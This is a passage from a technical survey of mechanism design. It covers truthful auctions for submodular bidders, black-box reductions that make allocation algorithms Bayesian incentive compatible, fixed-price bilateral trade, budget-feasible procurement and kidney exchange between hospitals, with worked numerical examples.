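To prove the ratio, MacRury and colleagues compare the bidder's scores with two independent sets of thresholds, constructing the scores so that the three sets are interchangeable in this comparison. Each item in the bundle goes to the set with the highest number for it, so the three sets' parts cover the whole bundle. By subadditivity, the parts' values add up to at least the bundle's value, so the bidder's part is worth at least a third of it on average. Relating this comparison to the actual sale loses another factor of 2, giving a ratio of 6. If all the bidders' distributions are identical, the ratio improves to about 5.45.

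### Two submodular bidders

With only two bidders, the benchmark is 2, which the seller achieves by giving everything to a random bidder. Until October 2026, no universally truthful mechanism with polynomial communication was known to beat it for submodular valuations. Qiu achieves a ratio of (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618 by giving away some items at random and auctioning the others:

1. Independently for each item, give it to bidder 1 for free with probability 0.382, give it to bidder 2 for free with probability 0.382, or set it aside with probability 0.236.
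2. Ask both bidders how much each item set aside would add to their free items.
3. For each of these items, the bidder with the higher report may buy it at the other's report.
4. Each bidder buys their favourite bundle among the items they may buy.

A bidder's report determines which items they may buy but not the prices. An honest bidder may buy exactly those items that would each, alone, add more than their price to the bidder's free items. With submodular valuations, an item never adds more to a larger bundle, so the bidder would not want any other item at its price. Lying therefore cannot help, whatever the rival does, and the mechanism is universally DSIC. It is also IR, because bidders may decline to buy. The argument fails for subadditive valuations. Suppose a bidder values any one or two of three items at 1 and all three at 2, and already has one for free. Each of the other items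 adds nothing alone, but the two together add 1. An honest report of 0 for each would prevent the bidder from buying the pair even at a very low price.

Neither the random giveaway nor the auction in Qiu's mechanism would be enough alone. Suppose there are 100 items. Bidder 1 needs only one of them and values it at 1, and bidder 2 values every item at 0.99. OPT is 99.01. If the seller auctioned everything, bidder 1 would outbid bidder 2 on every item, buy one and leave 99 unsold, for a welfare of 1. If the seller gave each item to a random bidder, welfare would be about 50.5. In Qiu's mechanism, bidder 1 almost certainly gets a free item and then reports 0 for the rest, so bidder 2 gets all the items set aside for the auction. Bidder 2 gets 61.8% of the items on average, and welfare is about 62.2, so OPT is about 1.59 times the mechanism's welfare.

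The mechanism also needs no more than 2m reported values and two demand queries. A later section covers how close to 1 the ratio can get for two bidders.

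## Turning any algorithm into a truthful mechanism when value distributions are known

Besides setting posted prices, a seller can use known value distributions to make an existing algorithm truthful without changing how it works. A black-box reduction runs any allocation algorithm on inputs of its choice, looks only at the results, and returns a Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) mechanism with almost the same expected welfare. Every allocation it uses comes from the algorithm, so the reduction does not need to know which allocations are feasible. Chawla and Sivan point out in *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* that this would let a firm add truthfulness as an outer layer to an algorithm it has tuned over time. The bidders' values must be independent, and the seller must be able to sample from each bidder's distribution.

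### Averaging over ranges of values

When each bidder has one private number, the monotonicity condition for BIC applies to a bidder's chance of winning averaged over the others' values. Hartline and Lucier (2018), in *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, show how to repair an algorithm that violates this condition.

Suppose a bidder's value is 10, 20 or 30 with equal probability, and the algorithm serves them with probability 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7 respectively. The probability of being served falls as the value rises from 10 to 20, so no payments make this algorithm truthful.

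If the bidder reports 10 or 20, the mechanism therefore picks one of the two at random, in proportion to their original probabilities, and passes it to the algorithm.

| Value | Chance under the algorithm | Chance after redrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average value obtained | 10.33 | 11 |

A bidder's chance of winning now never falls as the reported value rises, so payments exist that make truthful reporting optimal. For example, the seller can charge 10 to a winner who reports 10 or 20, and about 18.57 to a winner who reports 30.

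The algorithm still receives each of the three numbers a third of the time, so the other bidders' average chances stay the same. The mechanism can therefore repair every bidder's chances separately and at the same time. If it always passed on 10 instead of redrawing, the algorithm would receive 10 two thirds of the time, which could change the other bidders' chances.

Averaging the chances of winning at two neighbouring values is not always enough. If the chances were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 from the lowest value to the highest, averaging the last two would give 0.4, which is below 0.5, so the mechanism has to average all three. In general, Hartline and Lucier plot the cumulative chance of winning against the cumulative probability of the values, draw the highest convex curve that never rises above this plot, and average over the ranges where the curve lies below it. Expected welfare cannot fall,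 because the total chance of winning stays the same and some of it moves from lower to higher values.

Strategic bidding does not necessarily correct a flawed algorithm. Suppose 100 bidders compete for one item, and each has a very large value X with probability 1% and otherwise a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The algorithm picks the highest bidder, unless someone bids 0.0001 or less, in which case the highest of these low bidders wins. If everyone bids honestly, there is only about a 1% chance that anyone bids this low, so expected welfare is about 0.63X. But if the mechanism is individually rational (IR) and makes no positive transfers, almost everyone bids 0.0001 in equilibrium. The item then goes to a roughly random bidder, and expected welfare is about 0.01X.

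The seller usually has to estimate each bidder's chance of being served at each value by running the algorithm on random draws, and estimation errors can leave small dips where a higher value gives a lower chance. Hartline and Lucier remove the dips by grouping values into ranges and occasionally replacing the algorithm with a simpler rule, which picks a random bidder and serves them with a probability that rises by a fixed amount from each range to the next. These increases outweigh the dips, so the mixture is exactly BIC. If values are at most 1, the mechanism loses at most ε of expected welfare and runs in time of order n⁵/ε⁵, ignoring logarithms. For ten bidders and ε = 0.1, that is ten billion operations before constants.

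To find a winner's payment, the seller draws a random number below the winner's bid and runs the algorithm with that number in place of the bid and fresh draws for the other bidders. If the bidder loses this run, they pay their full bid. Otherwise, the seller reruns the algorithm with the original bid and new draws for the others until the bidder wins. If this takes T runs, the payment is (1 − T) times the bid. Payments are correct on average and never exceed the bid, so the mechanism is individually rational in every outcome. But the seller pays the winner whenever T is at least 2.

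### Matching replicas to surrogates

Valuations over bundles have no natural order from low to high, so there are no ranges to average over. For both single values and valuations over bundles, an allocation rule can be made BIC with suitable payments exactly when exchanging outcomes among a bidder's possible valuations cannot raise their total value. In the three-value example, the values 10 and 20 have a combined expected value of 10 · 0.6 + 20 · 0.2 = 10, and exchanging their chances would raise it to 14.

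Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian (2015), in *Bayesian incentive compatibility via matchings*, therefore reassign outcomes by solving a matching problem. For each bidder, the mechanism does the following:

1. Draw m − 1 valuations from the bidder's distribution and add the reported valuation at a random position. These m valuations are the replicas.
2. Draw m more valuations from the same distribution. These are the surrogates.
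3. For each surrogate, work out what the algorithm would give the bidder if they reported it and the others' valuations followed their distributions. Calculate each replica's expected value for each of these outcomes.
4. Match every replica to a different surrogate so that the total expected value is as high as possible, and set VCG prices for this matching.
5. Replace the bidder's report with the surrogate matched to it.

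The mechanism then runs the algorithm once on all the bidders' surrogates.

Suppose m = 2 and the bidder wants one of two items, valuing item a at 6 and item b at 5. The other replica values item a at 5 and item b at 1. Reporting surrogate 1 to the algorithm would win item a half the time, and reporting surrogate 2 would win item b half the time.

| | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The bidder | 3 | 2.5 |
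| The other replica | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The best matching gives the bidder surrogate 2 and the other replica surrogate 1, for a total value of 5. The bidder's presence does not reduce the other replica's value, so the price is 0 and the bidder's expected gain is 2.5. If the bidder reported an exaggerated value of 20 for a, they would get surrogate 1. The price would be 2, because the other replica's value would drop from 2.5 to 0.5, and the bidder's expected gain would fall to 1.

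Truth-telling is optimal because the matching is an exact VCG auction in which the bidder competes against replicas, and the bidder's report affects neither the replicas nor the surrogates. If the other bidders are honest, the algorithm also produces outcomes with the probabilities that the mechanism used to value them.

The surrogate matched to an honest bidder has the same distribution as the bidder's true valuation. The bidder's report is another draw from that distribution, placed at random among the replicas, so it is equally likely to be matched to each of the m surrogates. This requires a matching that uses every surrogate. If some were left unmatched, surrogates with attractive outcomes would reach the algorithm too often, and the other bidders' chances of each outcome would change.

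VCG payments leave an honest bidder with the increase in total value that their replica brings, so the bidder never loses on average. Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues (2017), in *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design*, describe payments that ensure an honest bidder never loses in any outcome. The mechanism runs a second time with all of the bidder's values multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. The bidder pays their value for the first outcome minus their value for the second, both according to the original report. An honest bidder's utility is therefore their value for the second outcome, which is never negative. The seller sometimes has to pay the bidder, as in Hartline and Lucier's mechanism.

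With enough replicas and surrogates, most replicas have a surrogate with a similar valuation. Matching these similar pairs would give almost the algorithm's welfare, and the best matching does at least as well. The best matching can also do better than averaging. When the replicas and the surrogates both have values 10, 20 and 30, it gives these values chances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and the average value obtained rises to 11.67.

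The number of surrogates needed depends on how varied the valuations can be. Dughmi and colleagues quote a bound of m = 1/(2ε^(Δ+1)) surrogates for a loss of at most 2ε per bidder. Δ is the doubling dimension, which is roughly how many independent numbers describe a valuation. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 500 surrogates for Δ = 2 and 50 billion for Δ = 10.

If a bidder has only a short list of possible valuations, the mechanism can match the whole distribution without drawing replicas. Bei and Huang (2010), in *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments*, treat each valuation as a buyer whose demand equals its probability, and each of the algorithm's outcomes as a product whose supply equals the probability of the report that leads to it. They sell the products at envy-free prices, meaning that no buyer would prefer a different product at its price. For combinatorial auctions,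 this gives ratios just above 2 for subadditive bidders and just above e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 for XOS bidders, the same as when bidders cooperate. These ratios hold only on average, and truthful reporting is only approximately optimal.

### Exact truthfulness with Bernoulli factories

The matching needs each replica's exact expected value for each surrogate's outcome, which is usually infeasible to calculate. The mechanism can estimate these values by running the algorithm many times, but the sampling error gives bidders a reason to lie.

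Dughmi and colleagues use a choice between two urns to show how sampling errors can make lying profitable. Urn A always yields an object worth 2 to the bidder. Urn B yields an object worth 1 with probability, say, 51% and an object worth 3 otherwise, so it is worth 1.98 on average. A mechanism that estimates this average from 100 draws will wrongly choose urn B about 38% of the time. The bidder can prevent this by claiming that the object worth 3 is worthless. The bidder gains less than 0.01 on average from this lie, so the mechanism is approximately BIC. More samples shrink the gain but don't remove it.

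The solution is to choose randomly, with probabilities that depend on the exact expected values even though the mechanism never learns them. This uses a Bernoulli factory, a procedure that tosses a coin with unknown probability p of heads and reports heads with probability exactly f(p), for a given function f. For f(p) = p², the procedure tosses the coin twice and reports heads if both tosses are heads. For f(p) = e^(p−1), it draws a number K from the Poisson distribution with mean 1, tosses the coin K times and reports heads if all the tosses are heads. Some functions have no Bernoulli factory. For example, no procedure with a finite number of tosses can report heads with probability 2p for every p up to 1/2, because it would have to turn a fair coin into one that always lands heads.

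If the urns' expected values v₁, …, vₘ lie between 0 and 1, Dughmi and colleagues choose urn i with a probability proportional to

e^(λvᵢ)

for some large number λ. Among all ways of randomising over the urns, this one maximises the bidder's expected value plus 1/λ times the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. The entropy term does not depend on the report, so it works like the bonus in an affine maximiser, and suitable payments make honesty exactly optimal. The loss is at most log m/λ. With λ = 10 and two urns worth 0.9 and 0.5, the mechanism picks the better one 98% of the time and loses 0.007 on average.

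To make this choice from samples, the mechanism runs a race:

1. Pick an urn at random.
2. Draw a number K from the Poisson distribution with mean λ, and take K samples from the urn. Turn each sample into a coin toss that lands heads with a probability equal to the sample's value.
3. If all K tosses land heads, choose this urn. Otherwise, start again.

The tosses all land heads with probability e^(λ(vᵢ−1)), so each urn wins the race with the right probability. With λ = 10 and urns worth 0.9 and 0.5, the race needs at most about 54 samples on average. If the better urn were worth only 0.1, the bound would be about 162,000. Dughmi and colleagues avoid this growth by first estimating the highest value and then raising all the values by the same amount, so that the highest is close to 1. This doesn't change the urns' relative probabilities.

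In the full mechanism, the urns are the surrogates' outcomes. Each surrogate has room for k replicas. The replicas choose surrogates in turn by running the race on value minus price. A surrogate's price rises if it fills up quickly, and depends only on earlier replicas' choices. At the end every surrogate is full, so the algorithm still receives the original distribution. The mechanism is exactly BIC and loses at most ε per bidder beyond the loss from the matching. But k must be of order m·log m/ε². With 500 surrogates and ε = 0.1, that is about 155 million replicas (mk) for each bidder, ignoring constants.

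### What the guarantee requires

The reductions preserve average welfare, but they can worsen an algorithm's worst-case ratio. Hartline and Lucier give an example in which the seller could always serve both bidders. Bidder 1's value is 1 or 100, and bidder 2's value is 10, 1,000 or 1,001, all equally likely. The algorithm serves the following bidders:

| | Bidder 2: 10 | Bidder 2: 1,000 or 1,001 |
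|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1: 100 | only bidder 1 | only bidder 2 |
| Bidder 1: 1 | only bidder 2 | both |

The algorithm's approximation ratio is 1.1. Under it, bidder 1 wins with probability 2/3 at value 1 but only 1/3 at value 100, so the mechanism redraws bidder 1's value. This raises the average value that bidder 1 obtains from 17 to 25.25. But when the values are 100 and 10, the mechanism serves bidder 2 alone half the time, so the expected welfare is 55 instead of 100, a ratio of about 1.8.

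Like other BIC mechanisms, these are truthful only on average and only if the other bidders are honest. Hartline and Lucier tried averaging repeatedly for each profile of reports to get a stronger guarantee, but in one example a bidder's chance of winning fell from 47% to 46% when their value rose from 1 to 2. It is an open question whether another reduction can preserve expected welfare with dominant-strategy truthfulness (DSIC), even when each bidder has one private number. *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* conjectures that none can.

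Both guarantees also depend on correct distributions. If the seller misjudges the rivals' values, the 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7 in the three-value example are wrong, and the mechanism may average over the wrong ranges. If the seller misjudges the bidder's own distribution, redrawing changes what the algorithm receives and therefore the other bidders' chances. Hartline and Lucier expect good estimates to be available in high-volume markets such as online advertising.

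The number of samples can be prohibitive even for one bidder with simple preferences. *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* studies a buyer who adds up independent values for n goods, where the algorithm knows which sets of goods the seller can supply but the reduction does not. It proves that every polynomial-time reduction loses a factor of order n^(1/4) of expected welfare on some algorithms. With two possible values for each of 20 goods, the buyer has about a million possible valuations, so an algorithm can violate the BIC condition in places that the reduction is very unlikely to find. To be truthful anyway, the reduction has to cut the allocation almost everywhere.

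### Without a known distribution

Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier proved in *On the Impossibility of Black-Box Transformations in Mechanism Design* (2011) that no comparable reduction works without a known distribution. Even when each bidder has one private number, every polynomial-time reduction that guarantees DSIC worsens some algorithms' worst-case approximation ratio by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of bidders. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Pass and Seth later extended the impossibility to reductions that are given the feasibility constraint.

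Some reductions need no value distribution but apply to narrower classes of problems. Dughmi and Roughgarden's lotteries cover many problems for which an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to OPT. *Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Huang, Wang and Zhou, 2011) preserves the approximation ratio of any algorithm for symmetric problems with one private number per bidder, where a feasible allocation stays feasible when the bidders are permuted. *On Black-Box Transformations in Downward-Closed Environments* (Suksompong, 2017) shows that, when the seller can always drop a winner, a reduction can preserve a constant fraction of the algorithm's welfare on every profile if there are only a constant number of possible values and they are far apart, but not for general values.

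### Objectives other than welfare

Averaging works for welfare because welfare is a sum over bidders, and each bidder's contribution depends only on their own value and outcome. Averaging can fail for the makespan, the time when the last of several machines finishes its jobs. In an example by Hartline and Lucier, five machines share ten equal jobs. Four machines complete two jobs an hour, and the fifth completes either one or two an hour with equal probability. If the fifth is fast, the algorithm gives every machine two jobs and all finish after one hour. If it is slow, the algorithm gives the machines 6, 1, 0, 0 and 3 jobs, which takes three hours.

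The fifth machine gets more work when it is slow, so the algorithm is not monotone and the mechanism redraws that machine's speed. The algorithm may then treat the machine as slow when it is fast, which gives a makespan of three hours, or as fast when it is slow, which gives two. The average makespan rises from 2 hours to 2.25.

Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier proved that every polynomial-time reduction from algorithms to BIC mechanisms increases the expected makespan of some algorithms by a factor polynomial in the number of machines. Chawla and Sivan explain that the reduction has to change some machines' workloads, but it can only use allocations that the algorithm produces when the reduction runs it. Most allocations with the right changes overload some other machine, and finding a good one can take exponentially many runs.

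A weaker kind of reduction needs an algorithm for a harder problem. *Understanding Incentives* (Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2013) reduces truthful optimisation of an objective to ordinary optimisation of that objective plus virtual welfare, a sum of adjusted values that can be negative. The resulting ratio is relative to the best BIC mechanism, which may be much worse than what is possible with honest participants. For the makespan, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates this combined objective within any finite factor unless P = NP. *Bayesian Truthful Mechanisms for Job Scheduling from Bi-criterion Approximation Algorithms* (Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2014) avoids this obstacle by discounting the makespan of the algorithm's solution when comparing it with the optimum, and obtains a mechanism with a ratio of 2.

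## When payments must balance, are capped or are banned

VCG can satisfy individual rationality (IR) without losing welfare because it can charge and pay whatever truthfulness requires. Payments are often restricted, however. A marketplace may have to pass on to the seller exactly what the buyer pays, a buyer may have a fixed budget, or the law may forbid payments altogether. Truthful mechanisms then lose welfare even with unlimited computing power, and sometimes with only two participants.

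### One seller, one buyer and no subsidy

Suppose a seller owns an item and values it at s, and a buyer values it at b. Welfare is b if they trade and s if they don't, so they should trade whenever b exceeds s. VCG achieves this by charging the buyer s and paying the seller b. If s is 3 and b is 8, the buyer pays 3, the seller receives 8, and someone else has to supply the other 5. In the auctions of earlier sections, VCG never paid a bidder because the auctioneer owned the items. Here the seller owns the item, so VCG pays the seller what it is worth to the buyer.

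Other payments cannot close the gap. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, if the two values are independent and spread over overlapping ranges, no mechanism that trades whenever b exceeds s can be Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC), interim IR and free of an expected deficit. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, give the condition behind the theorem. Let x(s, b) be the probability of trade, and let F and f be the distribution function and density of each trader's value. The largest average surplus that a BIC and interim IR mechanism with this trading rule can collect is the average, over both values, of

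[b − (1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b) − s − F_S(s)/f_S(s)] · x(s, b)

The first fraction reflects the surplus that the mechanism must leave to buyers with high values so that they do not pretend to have lower ones. The second reflects the surplus it must leave to sellers with low values so that they do not pretend to have higher ones.

If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the bracket equals 2(b − s) − 1. Efficient trade happens half the time and yields a gain of 1/6 averaged over all pairs of values, so the surplus is 2/6 − 1/2 = −1/6. VCG runs this deficit on average, and no efficient mechanism runs a smaller one.

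IR makes the deficit unavoidable. If the mechanism ran VCG and charged each trader 1/12 to take part, the fees would cover the average deficit without changing anyone's incentives. But a buyer with value b gains b²/2 on average from VCG, so buyers with values below about 0.41 would gain less than the fee and stay away, as would sellers with values above about 0.59.

Under the best mechanism without a subsidy, the buyer and seller trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4, which brings the surplus to 0. The table compares this mechanism with VCG and with a fixed price of 1/2, at which they trade if both accept.

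| | Average gain from trade | Average welfare | Ratio | Average subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.167 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Best BIC mechanism without a subsidy | 0.141 | 0.641 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.07 | 0 |

### Trading at a fixed price

Like the posted prices described earlier, a fixed price is dominant-strategy truthful (DSIC) and IR. It is also balanced, because the seller receives what the buyer pays. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2026) sketches why no other deterministic mechanism has all three properties. In a truthful mechanism, neither trader's payment can depend on their own report. Since the two payments are equal, the price can't depend on either report.

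Setting the price p at the median of the seller's distribution guarantees a ratio of 2. Let H be the part of the seller's average value that comes from values above p.

- If b is at least p, the two trade whenever the seller's value is at most p, which is half the time. Average welfare is b/2 + H, while OPT is at most b + H.
- If b is below p, they never trade, and average welfare is the seller's average value. Trading whenever b exceeds s would add at most b/2, since the seller's value is below b at most half the time. This is less than p/2, which is at most H, so OPT is at most twice the welfare.

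The designer can also draw the price at random from the seller's distribution. Call t the rank of a price if a share t of the seller's possible values lies below it, and let Q be the distribution from which the designer draws the rank. In the worst case, the seller's value is close to 0 with probability x and just above b otherwise. A price with a rank of at most x then leads to trade with probability t, and a price with a higher rank is too high for the buyer. Welfare as a fraction of OPT is therefore

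∫₀ˣ t dQ(t) + 1 − x

*On the Optimal Fixed-Price Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Cai and Wu, 2023) uses this formula, which goes back to Blumrosen and Dobzinski, to study a designer who has only a few samples. If the price is a single sample from the seller's distribution, its rank is uniformly random, so the fraction is 1 − x + x²/2. This is never below 1/2, so the ratio is 2. With more samples, the designer sorts them and picks one at random, with probabilities that favour certain positions. The table gives the best ratios for such rules.

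| Samples | Any two distributions | Both traders have the same distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.66 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.17 |
| Unlimited | 1.58 | 1.17 |

The limit of 1.58 in the middle column comes from using only ranks, which ignore how far apart the values are. Cai and Wu show that knowing only one trader's average value gives a ratio of 1.5, which is better than the ratio from ten samples.

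Even a designer who knows both distributions may have no price that achieves OPT. Suppose the seller's value is 0 or 1.01 with equal probability, and the buyer's value is 1, except for a 1% chance that it is 100. At a price of 1, the buyer always accepts, but the seller refuses if their value is 1.01. At a price of 1.01, the seller always accepts, but the buyer refuses unless their value is 100. Average welfare is about 1.5 at either price and OPT is about 2, so no price has a ratio better than about 1.33.

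The exact worst case is only slightly worse. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, prove that the best price always achieves more than 0.738024 of OPT and that no larger constant is possible, so the ratio is 1.355. Their proofs are computer-checked, and Jiang, Gao and Cai independently found the same number. In 2023, the best known guarantee was about 1.39. In the bad distributions, as in the example, the buyer's value is very occasionally enormous, but the seller's values are spread over a range. According to Cai and Wu, a designer who knows only one of the two distributions can achieve the same ratio by randomising the price.

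### Welfare and gains from trade

These ratios include value that the seller already had. If the seller values the item at 100 and the buyer at 110, a mechanism that never trades has a welfare ratio of 1.1, but it realises none of the possible gain of 10. Gains from trade count only the improvement, b − s, when a trade happens. A ratio for gains from trade also holds for welfare, but not the other way round.

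Fixed prices guarantee no constant ratio for gains from trade. Worthwhile trades can occur at many different price levels, and a single price allows only those in which the seller's value is below it and the buyer's value is above it. Lin and colleagues calculate how the guarantee worsens as the possible gains shrink relative to the seller's average value. The best price has a ratio of about 1.9 on the gains when the possible gains equal that value, 2.8 when they are a tenth of it, and 3.8 when they are a hundredth.

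Letting a deterministic DSIC mechanism keep some of the buyer's money, as long as it never runs a deficit, does not improve what it can achieve. For example, if the mechanism trades when s = 1 and b = 2, and also when s = 5 and b = 6, it must trade when s = 1 and b = 6. The buyer then pays at most 2, because a buyer with value 2 would also trade at that price, and the seller receives at least 5, because a seller with value 5 would also trade at that price. The mechanism therefore runs a deficit of at least 3.

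A randomised mechanism can avoid the deficit by trading in the first two cases only with some probability. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) shows that for some distributions this makes both traders better off than any fixed price does, by an arbitrarily large factor, even though the mechanism keeps some of the money. But it also proves that no DSIC, IR mechanism without a deficit guarantees a constant fraction of the gains from trade, even if the money it keeps counts as part of the gains.

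Weakening truthfulness helps more. Dobzinski and Shaulker let the buyer make a take-it-or-leave-it offer at or above a reserve price. The seller's dominant strategy is to accept any offer above their value, but the buyer has to know the seller's distribution to choose the best offer. Without the reserve, buyers offer too little. If the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 1, a buyer with value 0.8 would offer 0.4, and trade would happen 40% of the time instead of 80%. A reserve of 0.6 raises this to 60%, but shuts out buyers with values below 0.6. Dobzinski and Shaulker prove that some reserve always gives a welfare ratio of 1.34, just below the limit for fixed prices. Without a reserve, the ratio is 1.58.

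*Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) proves that the ratio falls to about 1.126 if the mechanism only has to be BIC and interim IR for both traders. This is the exact worst case over all pairs of independent distributions, and it also holds for markets with many buyers and sellers in which each buyer wants one item. The paper that gives the condition behind the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem proves that the exact ratio for gains from trade is 2. These mechanisms may charge a trader even if no trade takes place, so an honest trader can lose money in some outcomes. The designer and the traders also have to know the distributions.

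### Buying with a limited budget

In procurement, IR means that every seller receives at least their cost. Suppose a buyer with a budget B can buy one service from each of several sellers. Everyone knows that seller i's service is worth vᵢ to the buyer, but only the seller knows its cost cᵢ. A mechanism is budget-feasible if it is truthful and IR and its payments never add up to more than B. The benchmark is the most valuable set of sellers whose costs add up to at most B, which a buyer who knew the costs could buy from by paying each seller exactly their cost.

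No truthful deterministic mechanism that stays within its budget can guarantee more than half of the best total value. With a budget of 10 and two equally valuable services, a mechanism that guaranteed more would have to buy both services whenever their costs added up to at most 10. If each service costs 1, either seller could have claimed a cost of 9 and still won, so truthfulness requires paying each seller 9. The total of 18 exceeds the budget.

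Most research on this problem has aimed at the highest total value. The best ratios for values that simply add up are 3 for deterministic mechanisms and 2 for randomised ones, according to Eden, Goldner and colleagues (2026), in *From Welfare to Utility*. The 2 is optimal. But value alone ignores what the services cost the sellers, so Eden and colleagues study welfare, which is value minus cost. Their deterministic mechanism has a ratio of 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41:

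1. Drop every seller whose cost exceeds the budget or the value of their service.
2. Rank the others by value per unit of cost. Add them to a group in this order, as long as the next seller's cost is at most their share of the budget, where the group divides the budget in proportion to value.
3. Find the seller with the highest welfare, and the highest welfare that the other sellers could provide within the budget if the buyer could buy fractions of services. If the single seller's welfare is more than 1/(1 + √2) ≈ 41% of the others', buy only from that seller. Otherwise, buy from the group.
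4. Pay each chosen seller their threshold payment.

Suppose the budget is 10 and five services are each worth 10 and cost 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The group consists of the first four sellers, because the fifth's share would be only 2, which does not cover a cost of 3. The best single seller provides welfare of 9, well below 41% of the 31 that the others could provide, so the buyer takes the group. Each of the four could have claimed a cost of up to 2.5 and still been chosen, so each receives 2.5. The buyer spends the whole budget on services that cost 7 and gets welfare of 33. Paying all five sellers exactly their costs would also take 10 and would yield 40.

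Payments stay within the budget because no seller in the group could have won with a cost above their share, and the shares add up to B. For the ratio, suppose first that the mechanism buys from the single best seller. Their welfare w exceeds 1/(1 + √2) of what the others could provide, so OPT is less than (1 + √2)w + w. If the mechanism buys from the group instead, let FOPT be the highest welfare that all the sellers could provide within the budget if the buyer could buy fractions of services. FOPT is at least OPT. Eden and colleagues show that the sellers outside the group contribute to FOPT at most the group's own welfare plus that of the first rejected seller. Otherwise, that seller would have had enough value per unit of cost to join. The first rejected seller provides at most w, which is at most FOPT/(1 + √2), so

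FOPT ≤ 2 · welfare + FOPT/(1 + √2)

which means that FOPT, and therefore OPT, is at most 2 + √2 times the mechanism's welfare.

No deterministic mechanism can have a ratio below 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. Chen and colleagues proved this for value, and Eden and colleagues extended it to welfare by scaling up all values so much that the costs hardly matter.

The guarantee is much weaker when the services overlap, so that the buyer's valuation is submodular. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions*, give a mechanism that lowers its price offers step by step. If it buys the set S and the optimal set is O, it guarantees, up to a small additive error,

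v(S) − c(S) ≥ γ · v(O) − c(O)

where γ is 0.0877 if extra services never reduce the total value, and 0.0328 otherwise. This is not an ordinary approximation ratio, because γ reduces the optimal set's value but not its cost. If the optimal set is worth 100 and costs 20, the right-hand side is 8.77 − 20, which is negative, so the inequality promises nothing. It becomes useful only when the optimal set is worth more than about 11 times its cost. The weaker form is not specific to private costs, as no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant ratio for value minus cost even when the buyer knows all the costs.

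The buyer may care instead about their own profit, which is value minus payments. Eden and colleagues prove that no truthful mechanism guarantees any fixed share of this profit without information about the costs, even with one seller. To profit from a seller with a high cost, the buyer must offer a high price, and a seller with a low cost would accept it too. If the buyer knows the cost distributions, posted prices achieve a ratio of 5 relative to the best budget-feasible mechanism and never exceed the budget.

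All these results assume that each seller has one service. If a seller can have several, no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a bounded ratio. Suppose the budget is 10 and a single seller has item a, worth 1 to the buyer, and item b, worth 1,000. If a costs the seller 10 and b costs more than 10, the mechanism can afford only a, so a bounded ratio requires it to spend the whole budget on a. Now suppose that a costs nothing and b costs 10. The seller can report the first pair of costs and sell a for a profit of 10. Selling b would bring no profit, because the mechanism cannot pay more than 10. The buyer therefore gets a value of 1 instead of 1,001. *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* obtains constant ratios by using a weaker benchmark, the best affordable set after removing whichever seller contributes most to it.

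### Kidney exchange between hospitals

Many patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate one but is medically incompatible. Two such pairs can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. Paying for organs is illegal in most countries, so a kidney exchange cannot use VCG payments. *Mix and Match* (Ashlagi, Kash and colleagues, 2010) treats the hospitals as the participants. Each hospital reports its patient–donor pairs, and the exchange chooses a set of swaps. A hospital can hide some of its pairs and arrange swaps among those and any of its pairs that the exchange left out. Each hospital wants as many of its own patients as possible to receive a kidney, and welfare is the total number of patients who do.

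Guaranteeing every hospital as many transplants as it could arrange alone need not reduce the total number of swaps here. The exchange can start with the most swaps that each hospital can arrange internally. If more swaps are possible overall, it can always rearrange them to add another while keeping a kidney for every patient already matched. Repeating this leads to the largest possible number of swaps. The loss arises because a truthful exchange must also make it unprofitable for a hospital to withdraw only some of its pairs.

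In an example from Roth and colleagues, seven pairs form a line, and each can swap only with its neighbours. Hospital A owns pairs 1, 4, 5 and 6, and hospital B owns 2, 3 and 7:

1 (A) – 2 (B) – 3 (B) – 4 (A) – 5 (A) – 6 (A) – 7 (B)

Since seven is odd, at least one patient gets no kidney, so either A gets at most 3 or B gets at most 2. Ashlagi and colleagues use this to prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio below 2.

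- Suppose A gets at most 3. If A hides pairs 5 and 6, the only way to arrange two swaps among the remaining pairs is 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. A could then swap 5 with 6 internally and get 4. To remain truthful, the mechanism must arrange at most one swap when A reports only pairs 1 and 4.
- Suppose B gets at most 2. If B hides pairs 2 and 3, the only way to arrange two swaps is 4 with 5 and 6 with 7. B could then swap 2 with 3 internally and get 3, so the mechanism must again arrange at most one swap.

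In both cases, the mechanism achieves half of the optimum on a set of pairs that the hospitals might really have.

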